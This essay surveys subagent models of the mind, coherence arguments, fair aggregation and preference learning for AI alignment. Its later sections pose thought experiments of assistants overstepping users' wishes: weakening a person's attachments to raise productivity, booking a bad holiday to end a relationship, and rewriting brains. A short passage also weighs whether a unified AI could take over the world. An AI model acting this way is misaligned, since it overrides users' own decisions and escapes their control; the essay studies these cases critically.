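Like Sotala's protectors, Wentworth's vetoes explain why a person stays stuck in a situation that most of their parts would like to leave. But a committee member's veto is absolute, while a protector wins with a large bid that a larger one can beat. A member also vetoes a change only if it really would be worse by the member's own ranking, whereas a protector may be wrong about the disaster it predicts. Vetoes also can't explain relapse. Someone who puts the phone away when calm and picks it up when stressed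 has moved from one option to another and back, which a committee of fixed members would never approve unless stress counted as part of the situation. Wentworth's model therefore describes Eric, who can't say no to anyone, better than it describes the phone user.

### Contracts and missing preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew his claim that there is nothing wrong with incomplete preferences, after a colleague persuaded him that veto-holders can do better by making a contract. In the example, John and David share pizzas. David scores mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, while John scores mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni.

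These preferences have no utility function. If a missing preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have to equal both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would also have to be equal. The first pizza committee doesn't have this problem, because plain cheese could score 0, pepperoni and mushroom 1 each, and both toppings together 2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that John and David have mushroom pizza on 40 evenings and could trade it for anchovy. On another 80 evenings they have anchovy and could trade it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they make no trades. Under the contract, John gives up his veto over trading for anchovy, and a coin toss at the signing decides whether David gives up his veto over trading for pepperoni.

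| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 40 | 80 | 0 | 280 | 160 |
| Contract, on average | 0 | 80 | 40 | 320 | 200 |

They eat as much anchovy as before, on average, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, and both are better off. Wentworth argued that a group has reason to keep making contracts until no such gaps remain, and that it will then act as a single agent with a utility function.

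*Why Not Subagents?* lists most of the assumptions the argument depends on. The members must have the same expectations about future offers, bargaining must not break down, and the contract must be binding. The argument also assumes that they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which makes more sense if a designer or evolution draws up the contract for them. The post gives an intuitive argument and leaves a rigorous proof to others.

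The philosopher Elliott Thornley had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He went through the theorems that writers on AI safety often cited as proof that an agent without a utility function will do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done. He found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, assumes completeness and doesn't mention losses.

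Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If they swap the egg for the album and then the album for the original egg minus a dollar, they lose a dollar. They can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley proved that this policy never requires acting against a preference, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

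A commenter answered with a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can drain it of money, its preferences contain no cycles. The commenter noted that pricing every swap already assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles, and doesn't show that every agent without a utility function is liable to lose out. The commenter shared the doubts about completeness but thought others had raised them before.

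Thornley also replied to Wentworth that John and David lose out only because they judge each trade separately. If they know that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can accept anchovy as a step towards it without a contract. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know what offers are coming, and Thornley answered that they can plan with probabilities. Together, their arguments support the fairly modest conclusion that avoiding waste doesn't by itself require a utility function, but subagents that can make binding commitments can often gain by moving towards one.

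Human subagents are bad at binding themselves to agreements. Someone who resolves to stay out of the next argument with their partner has made something like a contract, but the part that takes over when the subject comes up doesn't keep it. If parts could enforce their agreements on each other, there would be much less akrasia.

### Utility functions that fit anything

So far, the options have been ordinary outcomes such as pizzas. Someone who believes that people have utility functions can reply that the outcomes should include more, such as the person's history or inner state. The traveller's two New Yorks show that this can work, but there is no limit to how much detail can be added. If the exact sequence of things a person does in their life scores 1 and every other sequence scores 0, then the person has maximised utility whatever they did.

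*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023) avoids this by reserving "strong coherence" for systems that behave as if they maximise one fixed utility function over states of the world. Its pseudonymous author thinks neither people nor other animals qualify. The comments show that which systems qualify depends heavily on that wording. One commenter imagined an agent whose utility is an observer's rating of how well it follows a moral rule, and another called that agent a utility maximiser like any other. A third suggested that a language model is strongly coherent if its utility function is allowed to cover only the next piece of text it produces.

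A defender of utility functions doesn't have to go to that extreme. Adding only stress to the phone example gives four outcomes and a sensible utility function, in which the phone scores higher when the person is stressed and letting the mind wander scores higher when they are calm. The function also predicts that the person will choose the phone on the next stressful day. For predicting behaviour, this is a good answer to Sotala.

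It is much less helpful to a machine that has to act on the person's behalf. Both columns below fit every choice the person has made between the phone and letting their mind wander.

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, mind wandering | 10 | 2 |
| Calm, phone | 9 | 1 |
| Stressed, phone | 2 | 10 |
| Stressed, mind wandering | 1 | 9 |

A machine using the first function would try to keep the person calm, while one using the second would try to keep them stressed. Choices between the phone and a wandering mind don't show which function is right, because the person makes each choice in whatever state they are already in, whereas the machine may be able to change that state. Other evidence would help, such as the person's decision to take a holiday or what they say about stress. But a calm part may have booked the holiday, so even with a utility function that covers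 both parts, the machine would still have to decide which one to believe.

### Dividing influence fairly

A commenter on Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* wrote that seeing the mind as a collection of agents with separate utility functions would be "a win", because aligning an AI with a collection of agents is not too hard once there is a reasonable way to divide utility fairly between them. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to do this.

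One way to combine subagents is bargaining. In John Nash's 1950 solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose two parts of a person are dividing ten free hours, one wanting the phone and the other wanting to let the mind wander. If failing to agree would waste all ten hours, they get five each. If the person instead spends four hours on the phone and wastes the other six whenever the parts can't agree, the phone part's gain from x hours is x − 4 and the other part's gain is 10 − x. The product is largest at x = 7, so the phone part gets seven hours. It gets the two extra hours only because phone use is the default, which is a poor reason for a machine to favour it.

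Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's moral parliament is another way to divide influence. Someone who is unsure which ethical theory is true gives each theory delegates in proportion to how probable they think it is, and the delegates debate and vote. Sotala doubts that subagents care about ethical theories, and it is also hard to say how many delegates each subagent should get. A fear of humiliation isn't true or false in the way a theory is, so probability can't determine its number of delegates, and its actual power rises and falls with the person's mood. A parliament also doesn't automatically protect minorities, since a majority could vote to build a successor that leaves the others out.

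Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proved in 2017 that the shares shouldn't even stay fixed when the parties have different beliefs. Critch considered people who jointly own a machine, and asked which policies are efficient, in the sense that no other policy looks better to one owner without looking worse to another. After a series of observations h, an efficient policy maximises

w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h],

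where w is an owner's initial weight, P(h) is the probability that owner gave to what in fact happened, and E[U | h] is the utility that owner now expects. Owners who predicted well gain influence. Each would accept this beforehand, because each expects to be the better predictor.

Suppose Eric's protector predicts a 90 percent chance that people will be angry if he says no, his planning system predicts 20 percent, and the two start with equal weights. If he says no and nobody minds, the planner ends up with eight times the protector's weight, because it gave that outcome an 80 percent chance and the protector gave it 10 percent. Sotala suggested that brains may do something similar when they favour subagents that have predicted well. But Eric never gets this correction, because the protector stops him from saying no.

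Critch's theorem is about efficiency, and under it parts gain or lose weight as if they had bet on their predictions. A value learner that followed it could therefore give too little weight to a part that predicts badly but cares about something important. Eric would presumably want a machine to correct his protector's forecast without giving less weight to protecting him from humiliation.

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether a well-run group should end up with a utility function at all. He proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which agents at every scale are coalitions whose members negotiate compromises that needn't maximise any expected utility. One of his examples is that animals consist of many cells. A critic replied that cells are small because a large cell couldn't exchange nutrients and waste fast enough, and that the theory predicts nothing unless subagents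 are big enough to count as negotiators.

In a simple example, Alice and Bob each want as many cakes as possible, and they build a machine that maximises the sum of their utilities. If Alice's cakes turn out slightly cheaper to make, she gets all of them. The deal can still be good for both in advance if neither knows whose cakes will be cheaper, since each has an even chance of getting a little more than twice what an equal split would give them. Once Bob has lost, he has every reason to want to back out, but the machine can hold him to the agreement. A losing subagent in a human mind keeps whatever power it had before, which is a reason to expect human minds to keep compromising even where a weighted sum would be more efficient.

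### Divided systems that act as one

A divided mind can still behave consistently. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* suggests that people come closest to maximising a utility function when a single subagent is in control, or when the subagents can trade with each other. Someone exchanging shares for money is usually fairly consistent, but the same person may trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates on different occasions. Kulveit also thought that an optimisation process that selected for consistency might unify such a mind by letting one subagent wipe out the others.

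Sotala took up the question for AI in December 2023, in response to an argument that complex systems have too much internal conflict to pursue a single goal, so people should worry less about an AI taking over the world. He agreed that the conflict is real. For example, an AI might give most of its attention to a subsystem that plans nanotechnology, and that subsystem might keep refining theoretical details long after they had stopped being useful. The other subsystems could stop it only if they could change the AI's priorities, but then each would have a reason to seize control of those priorities.

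But Sotala also held that people and organisations can largely act as if they had unified goals, even though they often act against those goals too. He thought that therapy and some kinds of meditation make people more unified, and that a designer could build similar mechanisms into an AI. How divided an AI was would depend on its training. One trained for a single goal might have little reason for inner conflict, while one trained among other agents, under social pressures like those people face, might have nearly as much as a person. Sotala concluded that the first superintelligent AI would probably be too divided to take over the world. He didn't find this very reassuring, because developers would keep building new ones, and sooner or later one would be unified enough to succeed.

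## What happens when a machine learns from a divided person

In the 2016 paper, Sotala sketched his own value learner. He expected a person's values to conflict and wanted the machine to predict how the person would resolve the conflicts.

### Sotala's value learner

The machine first learns what this person finds rewarding. Food and pain matter to everyone, and Sotala adds emotions, moral intuitions and perhaps needs such as autonomy. The machine then maps the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each, and uses the map to rank outcomes. Where the ranking is uncertain, it estimates how much reward the person would get from living with an outcome, and how much they would come to value it as a result.

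Sotala saw no theoretical reason to expect consistent rankings. To deal with contradictions, he borrowed an account of moral reasoning from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Someone may feel that abortion is wrong when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They go back and forth until they settle on the view that feels right. Sotala suggested the machine could predict which view that would be.

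For a machine like this, changing people might be easier than satisfying them. It could, for example, rewrite their brains so that everything felt rewarding. Sotala's safeguard is an approval check, in which the machine tests its actions against the values it has learned. If the person, judging by those values, would not approve of the rewriting, the machine is not allowed to do it.

Sotala admitted that reflection might not have a single result, because an intuition that loses one dilemma may be weaker in the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's ambition has a strength of 6, their attachment to family 5 and their wish for rest 4, and that losing halves an intuition's strength. They have to decide whether to work late or get home for dinner, and whether to spend Sundays visiting their parents or resting. If they think about work first, ambition beats family, which drops to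 2.5 and loses to rest, so they spend Sundays resting. If they think about Sundays first, family beats rest and they visit their parents.

Sotala suggested that if there is no single correct set of final values, the machine could nudge the person towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, as long as their current values permit nudging. But those current values conflict. The phone user might approve of a machine that gradually removed their interest in the phone when asked in a calm moment, and object when stressed. Sotala didn't say whether the machine should ask them when they are calm or when they are stressed.

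### Three possible targets

Kulveit raised the same problem in 2018 in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, where he listed four things that aligning a machine with a many-part mind could mean. The machine could go by the mind's decisions alone, or it could also ask questions. It could copy the whole mind, including its way of reaching decisions. Or it could try to do what the person wants, which leaves the machine to work out what that means. Kulveit pointed out that a carefully chosen question can give one part more of a say than another, so asking questions is less safe than it sounds. After a hard day, "Do you want to relax?" and "Do you want to waste another evening?" may get answers from different parts of the phone user.

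In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) developed this into a toy model in which a person consists of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and an aggregation rule. A machine could align itself with the final decision, the parts, or the whole system.

In their example of the first target, a person asks an AI assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant works out that friends, family, sports and art compete with work for the person's attention, and that the person would get more done if they stopped caring about these things. It may understand that this isn't what the person really wants, but it is aligned with the request, so it goes ahead. A machine that serves only the final decision has no reason to protect the parts of the person that lost, and it can make its job easier by weakening them.

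A machine that serves the parts can go wrong in the opposite way. For example, someone asks an assistant to help choose a holiday destination for them and their partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that the person is staying in the relationship only for fear of living alone, and would leave on reflection. So it books somewhere horrible to cause a break-up. The assistant may be right about the relationship, but it has overridden a decision the person had made.

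The third target is roughly what a large neural network learns if it imitates everything about a person. Kulveit and Hadshar worry that as the system becomes more capable, the balance between the parts could change without anyone intending it. Some values take more computation than others, so the parts may not gain power at the same rate.

Sotala's design is closest to this third target, because it maps a person's values and also predicts how the person would reconcile them. The approval check should stop the assistant in the productivity example, since few people would approve of losing interest in their families. It is less reliable in the holiday example. The person would be horrified today, but a machine that relies on predicting what they would think after reflection could conclude that they would eventually approve.

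Both stories are thought experiments that assume an assistant with great skill at modelling people and very little common sense about when to intervene. Still, they show that "do what the person wants" is not a complete instruction, although it is complete enough for some things. For example, Kulveit noted in 2018 that subagents should easily agree that it is better not to die a horrible death.

### Following instructions instead

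Alexey Turchin, who has written several papers on the idea of human values, thinks that AI developers should stop looking for them. In the comments under *The self-unalignment problem*, he argued that the idea assumes a stable set of preferences, but a thirsty person stops wanting a drink after having one. Someone may also have both a rule against drinking alcohol and a desire to drink it, and the balance between them keeps shifting. Turchin proposed that an AI should do what it is told and avoid doing damage, since death, bodily harm and the destruction of civilisation are simpler to describe than everything people care about. People could write the definitions themselves, starting from existing laws.

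Kulveit replied that the problem doesn't depend on any notion of human values. Doing what someone says is roughly the same as aligning with their final decision, so it has the same weaknesses. Understanding a request takes a fairly complex model of what the person means by it. Almost any action risks some damage, so a strict ban on damage could prevent the machine from doing anything. A capable learner will also work out what led the person to say the words. Another commenter doubted that damage is simple to define, since people disagree about whether some kinds of surgery harm the body or improve it.

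Turchin answered that a household robot will have learned from a very large dataset which outcomes are good and bad in almost every situation it meets. That is reasonable for ordinary requests. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a similar goal by arguing that mistakes matter less in a system that follows instructions safely than in one that pursues its own long-term aims as hard as it can. For example, a robot with a slightly wrong idea of tidiness would put the cups in the wrong cupboard.

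But neither argument helps when the instructions conflict. On Sunday evening the phone user tells the assistant to block social media all week, and on Tuesday, after a bad meeting, they tell it to lift the block. If the assistant obeys the latest instruction, it favours whichever part of the user spoke last.

### Telling goals from mistakes

A machine can't settle the matter just by watching the phone user for long enough without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The machine can observe only the behaviour, not the reward function or the planner.

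Suppose someone always looks at the phone when stressed and always lets their mind wander when calm. Each row below explains this perfectly.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| The phone when stressed, a wandering mind when calm | Always does what they want |
| A wandering mind when stressed, the phone when calm | Always does the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
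| A wandering mind at all times | Chooses well when calm, gives in to habit when stressed |

Behaviour alone can't show which row is right, though most people would pick the last one. A planner can be any rule at all, so any reward function can fit any behaviour when paired with some planner. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation.

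When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The first three rows need little more than a record of what the person does, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The last row also has to describe how stress distorts the person's choices. Even if a machine arrived at the last row, the opposite explanation would be about as simple. In that explanation, the person hates letting their mind wander, and does it when calm because that is when they choose badly.

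Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are among the simplest. They conjecture that sensible ones are more complicated, and cite evidence that people's judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. The conjecture seems right, but the theorem is less bleak than it sounds. People work out what others want all the time, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think a machine will need some too.

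Armstrong later proposed that feelings of regret carry information about what a person really wants. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, pointed out that someone could regret every choice they made, in which case the machine would learn nothing from their regret. The phone user's case is harder, because a calm part may regret the evening on the phone while a stressed part regrets having blocked it.

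A subagent model can supply some of what is missing. If stress shifts control from planning to habit, as the experiments on rats suggest, then the machine has evidence from outside the behaviour it is trying to explain for preferring the last row of the table. But the model also adds unknowns, because the machine has to infer a reward function for every part and a rule for how the parts compete, instead of one reward function and one planner. It can also reverse each part in the same way as before. For example, Eric's protector might be trying to avoid humiliation, or seeking it and failing.

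Even with a correct subagent model, the machine would learn only which part made each choice, not which part's wishes should count. Sotala answers that question by preferring liking over wanting, which is a normative assumption like Armstrong's.

### Learning from inconsistent choices

Researchers who have built systems to learn from inconsistent behaviour have had to make assumptions of this kind. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together, described in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their motivating example was someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

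The program learned from the paths of simulated characters walking through a small town to find something to eat. One character heads for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. The program can model this as the kind of discounting that makes people take ten dollars today over eleven tomorrow, combined with a failure to foresee the temptation. Another character takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop, as someone who knew their own weakness might.

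The researchers then showed three trips by one character, two ending at a donut shop and one at the cafe. The program gave a 59 percent probability that the character preferred the cafe, whereas a version without this kind of discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent chose the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is consistent with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people favoured temptation as the explanation for the detour into the donut shop, but they had already seen the character go to the cafe twice. When 71 others wrote their own explanations without that background, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common than temptation.

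The program needs to model only one agent with a bias. It takes the character's real preference to be whatever the character would choose without discounting, which here is the cafe. That standard is sensible for donuts, but it favors the planner by definition. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes further and suggests that an AI adviser with a duty to act in a client's interests might help correct such inconsistencies.

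More recent methods let the goal change. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) assume that at each step an animal or person is pursuing one of a fixed number of goals, and pursuing it nearly as well as possible. A small neural network estimates the current goal from what has happened so far.

The researchers first tested their method, PRISM, on a simulated agent whose goals they knew. The agent tries to reach one corner of a grid, grows more frustrated each time it hits a barrier, and becomes increasingly likely to give up and head for the opposite corner. PRISM's estimate of which goal was in control closely followed the agent's hidden frustration, which is encouraging for modelling stress. It was less good at estimating how much each goal was worth. The paper reports that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but by its own figures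 a method that assumes a single goal did better on the first goal, with an error of 2.06 against PRISM's 2.40.

The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours exploring a dark maze, with one spot where they could drink at most once every 90 seconds. With three goals, PRISM inferred what look like the goals of seeking water, going home and exploring. On data it had not trained on, it gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52 percent, compared with about 42 percent for the same model with one goal.

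The fit kept improving as the researchers allowed more goals. They stopped at three for the mice because the gains were getting smaller and the task had two obvious objectives. For people steering a robot arm, the fit had not levelled off at six goals, but the researchers presented four because the extra ones were brief adjustments that they couldn't name. The number of goals is therefore partly the modeller's choice, so a person whose behaviour PRISM explains with five goals need not have five subagents.

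PRISM also leaves out much of what Sotala describes. Only one goal acts at a time, so goals can't compromise or veto each other, and a conflict that left the person doing nothing would look like a goal of doing nothing. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related approach to people in repeated public goods games, where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. It allows players to move between hidden intentions over time, but it has the same basic problem as PRISM. Many different rewards can produce the same behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

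### Clicks and ratings

This problem already exists on a large scale in social media, where ranking systems learn mostly from what people click, share and reply to. In 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger and 46 percent attacked a political out-group, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose.

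Here the machine seems to have learned from the habit system and ignored the planner. It may also have learned from a single agent who reads angry posts to stay informed and doesn't enjoy them. When the researchers listened to the planner instead, by re-ranking the posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

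Developers of chatbots rely more on deliberate judgments. In the usual form of preference training, raters compare two answers and a model learns to give each answer a score r. The model's probability that a rater prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

This averages conflicting preferences together. Suppose a user wants blunt criticism when calm and reassurance when stressed, and 70 percent of their ratings come from stressful days. If the model can't distinguish the two moods, reassurance scores about 0.85 higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards reassurance on calm days as well. Averaging removes cycles completely. If raters prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each two times in three, the model fits the ratings best by giving all three the same score and predicting even odds for every pair.

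Yifan Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, named after the standard formula, addresses cycles by representing each answer with several numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, three answers sit at equal distances around a circle, and each beats the next. This can represent a cycle accurately, but the chatbot still has to give an answer, and the user's circular preferences don't determine which.

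### Norms in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target and leave out much of what people value. They think an AI should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards.

This is attractive for a divided person because a role can include rules for handling conflicting instructions. Many casinos let gamblers ban themselves and then refuse to lift the ban until a fixed period has passed. They can do this without knowing the gambler's utility function. An assistant could treat the phone user's Sunday instruction the same way.

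The best reply comes from a commenter under *The self-unalignment problem*, who defended using people's preferences about their own preferences. The commenter accepted that reflecting on these could lead to many different outcomes, but thought plenty of them would be good. For the commenter, the important thing was that people trust the process by their own standards. Kulveit answered that he was less worried about multiple outcomes than about starting a process nobody understands. He would trust people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of ever more powerful language models that deliberated for as long and decided how to train their successors.

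If the commenter is right, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have less reason to give up on preferences, since agreeing on a role's standards is a way of reflecting on what people want. Negotiation also still requires choosing between a person's parts. The casino's rule works because somebody decided in advance that the gambler who signs the form should overrule the one who comes back a week later.
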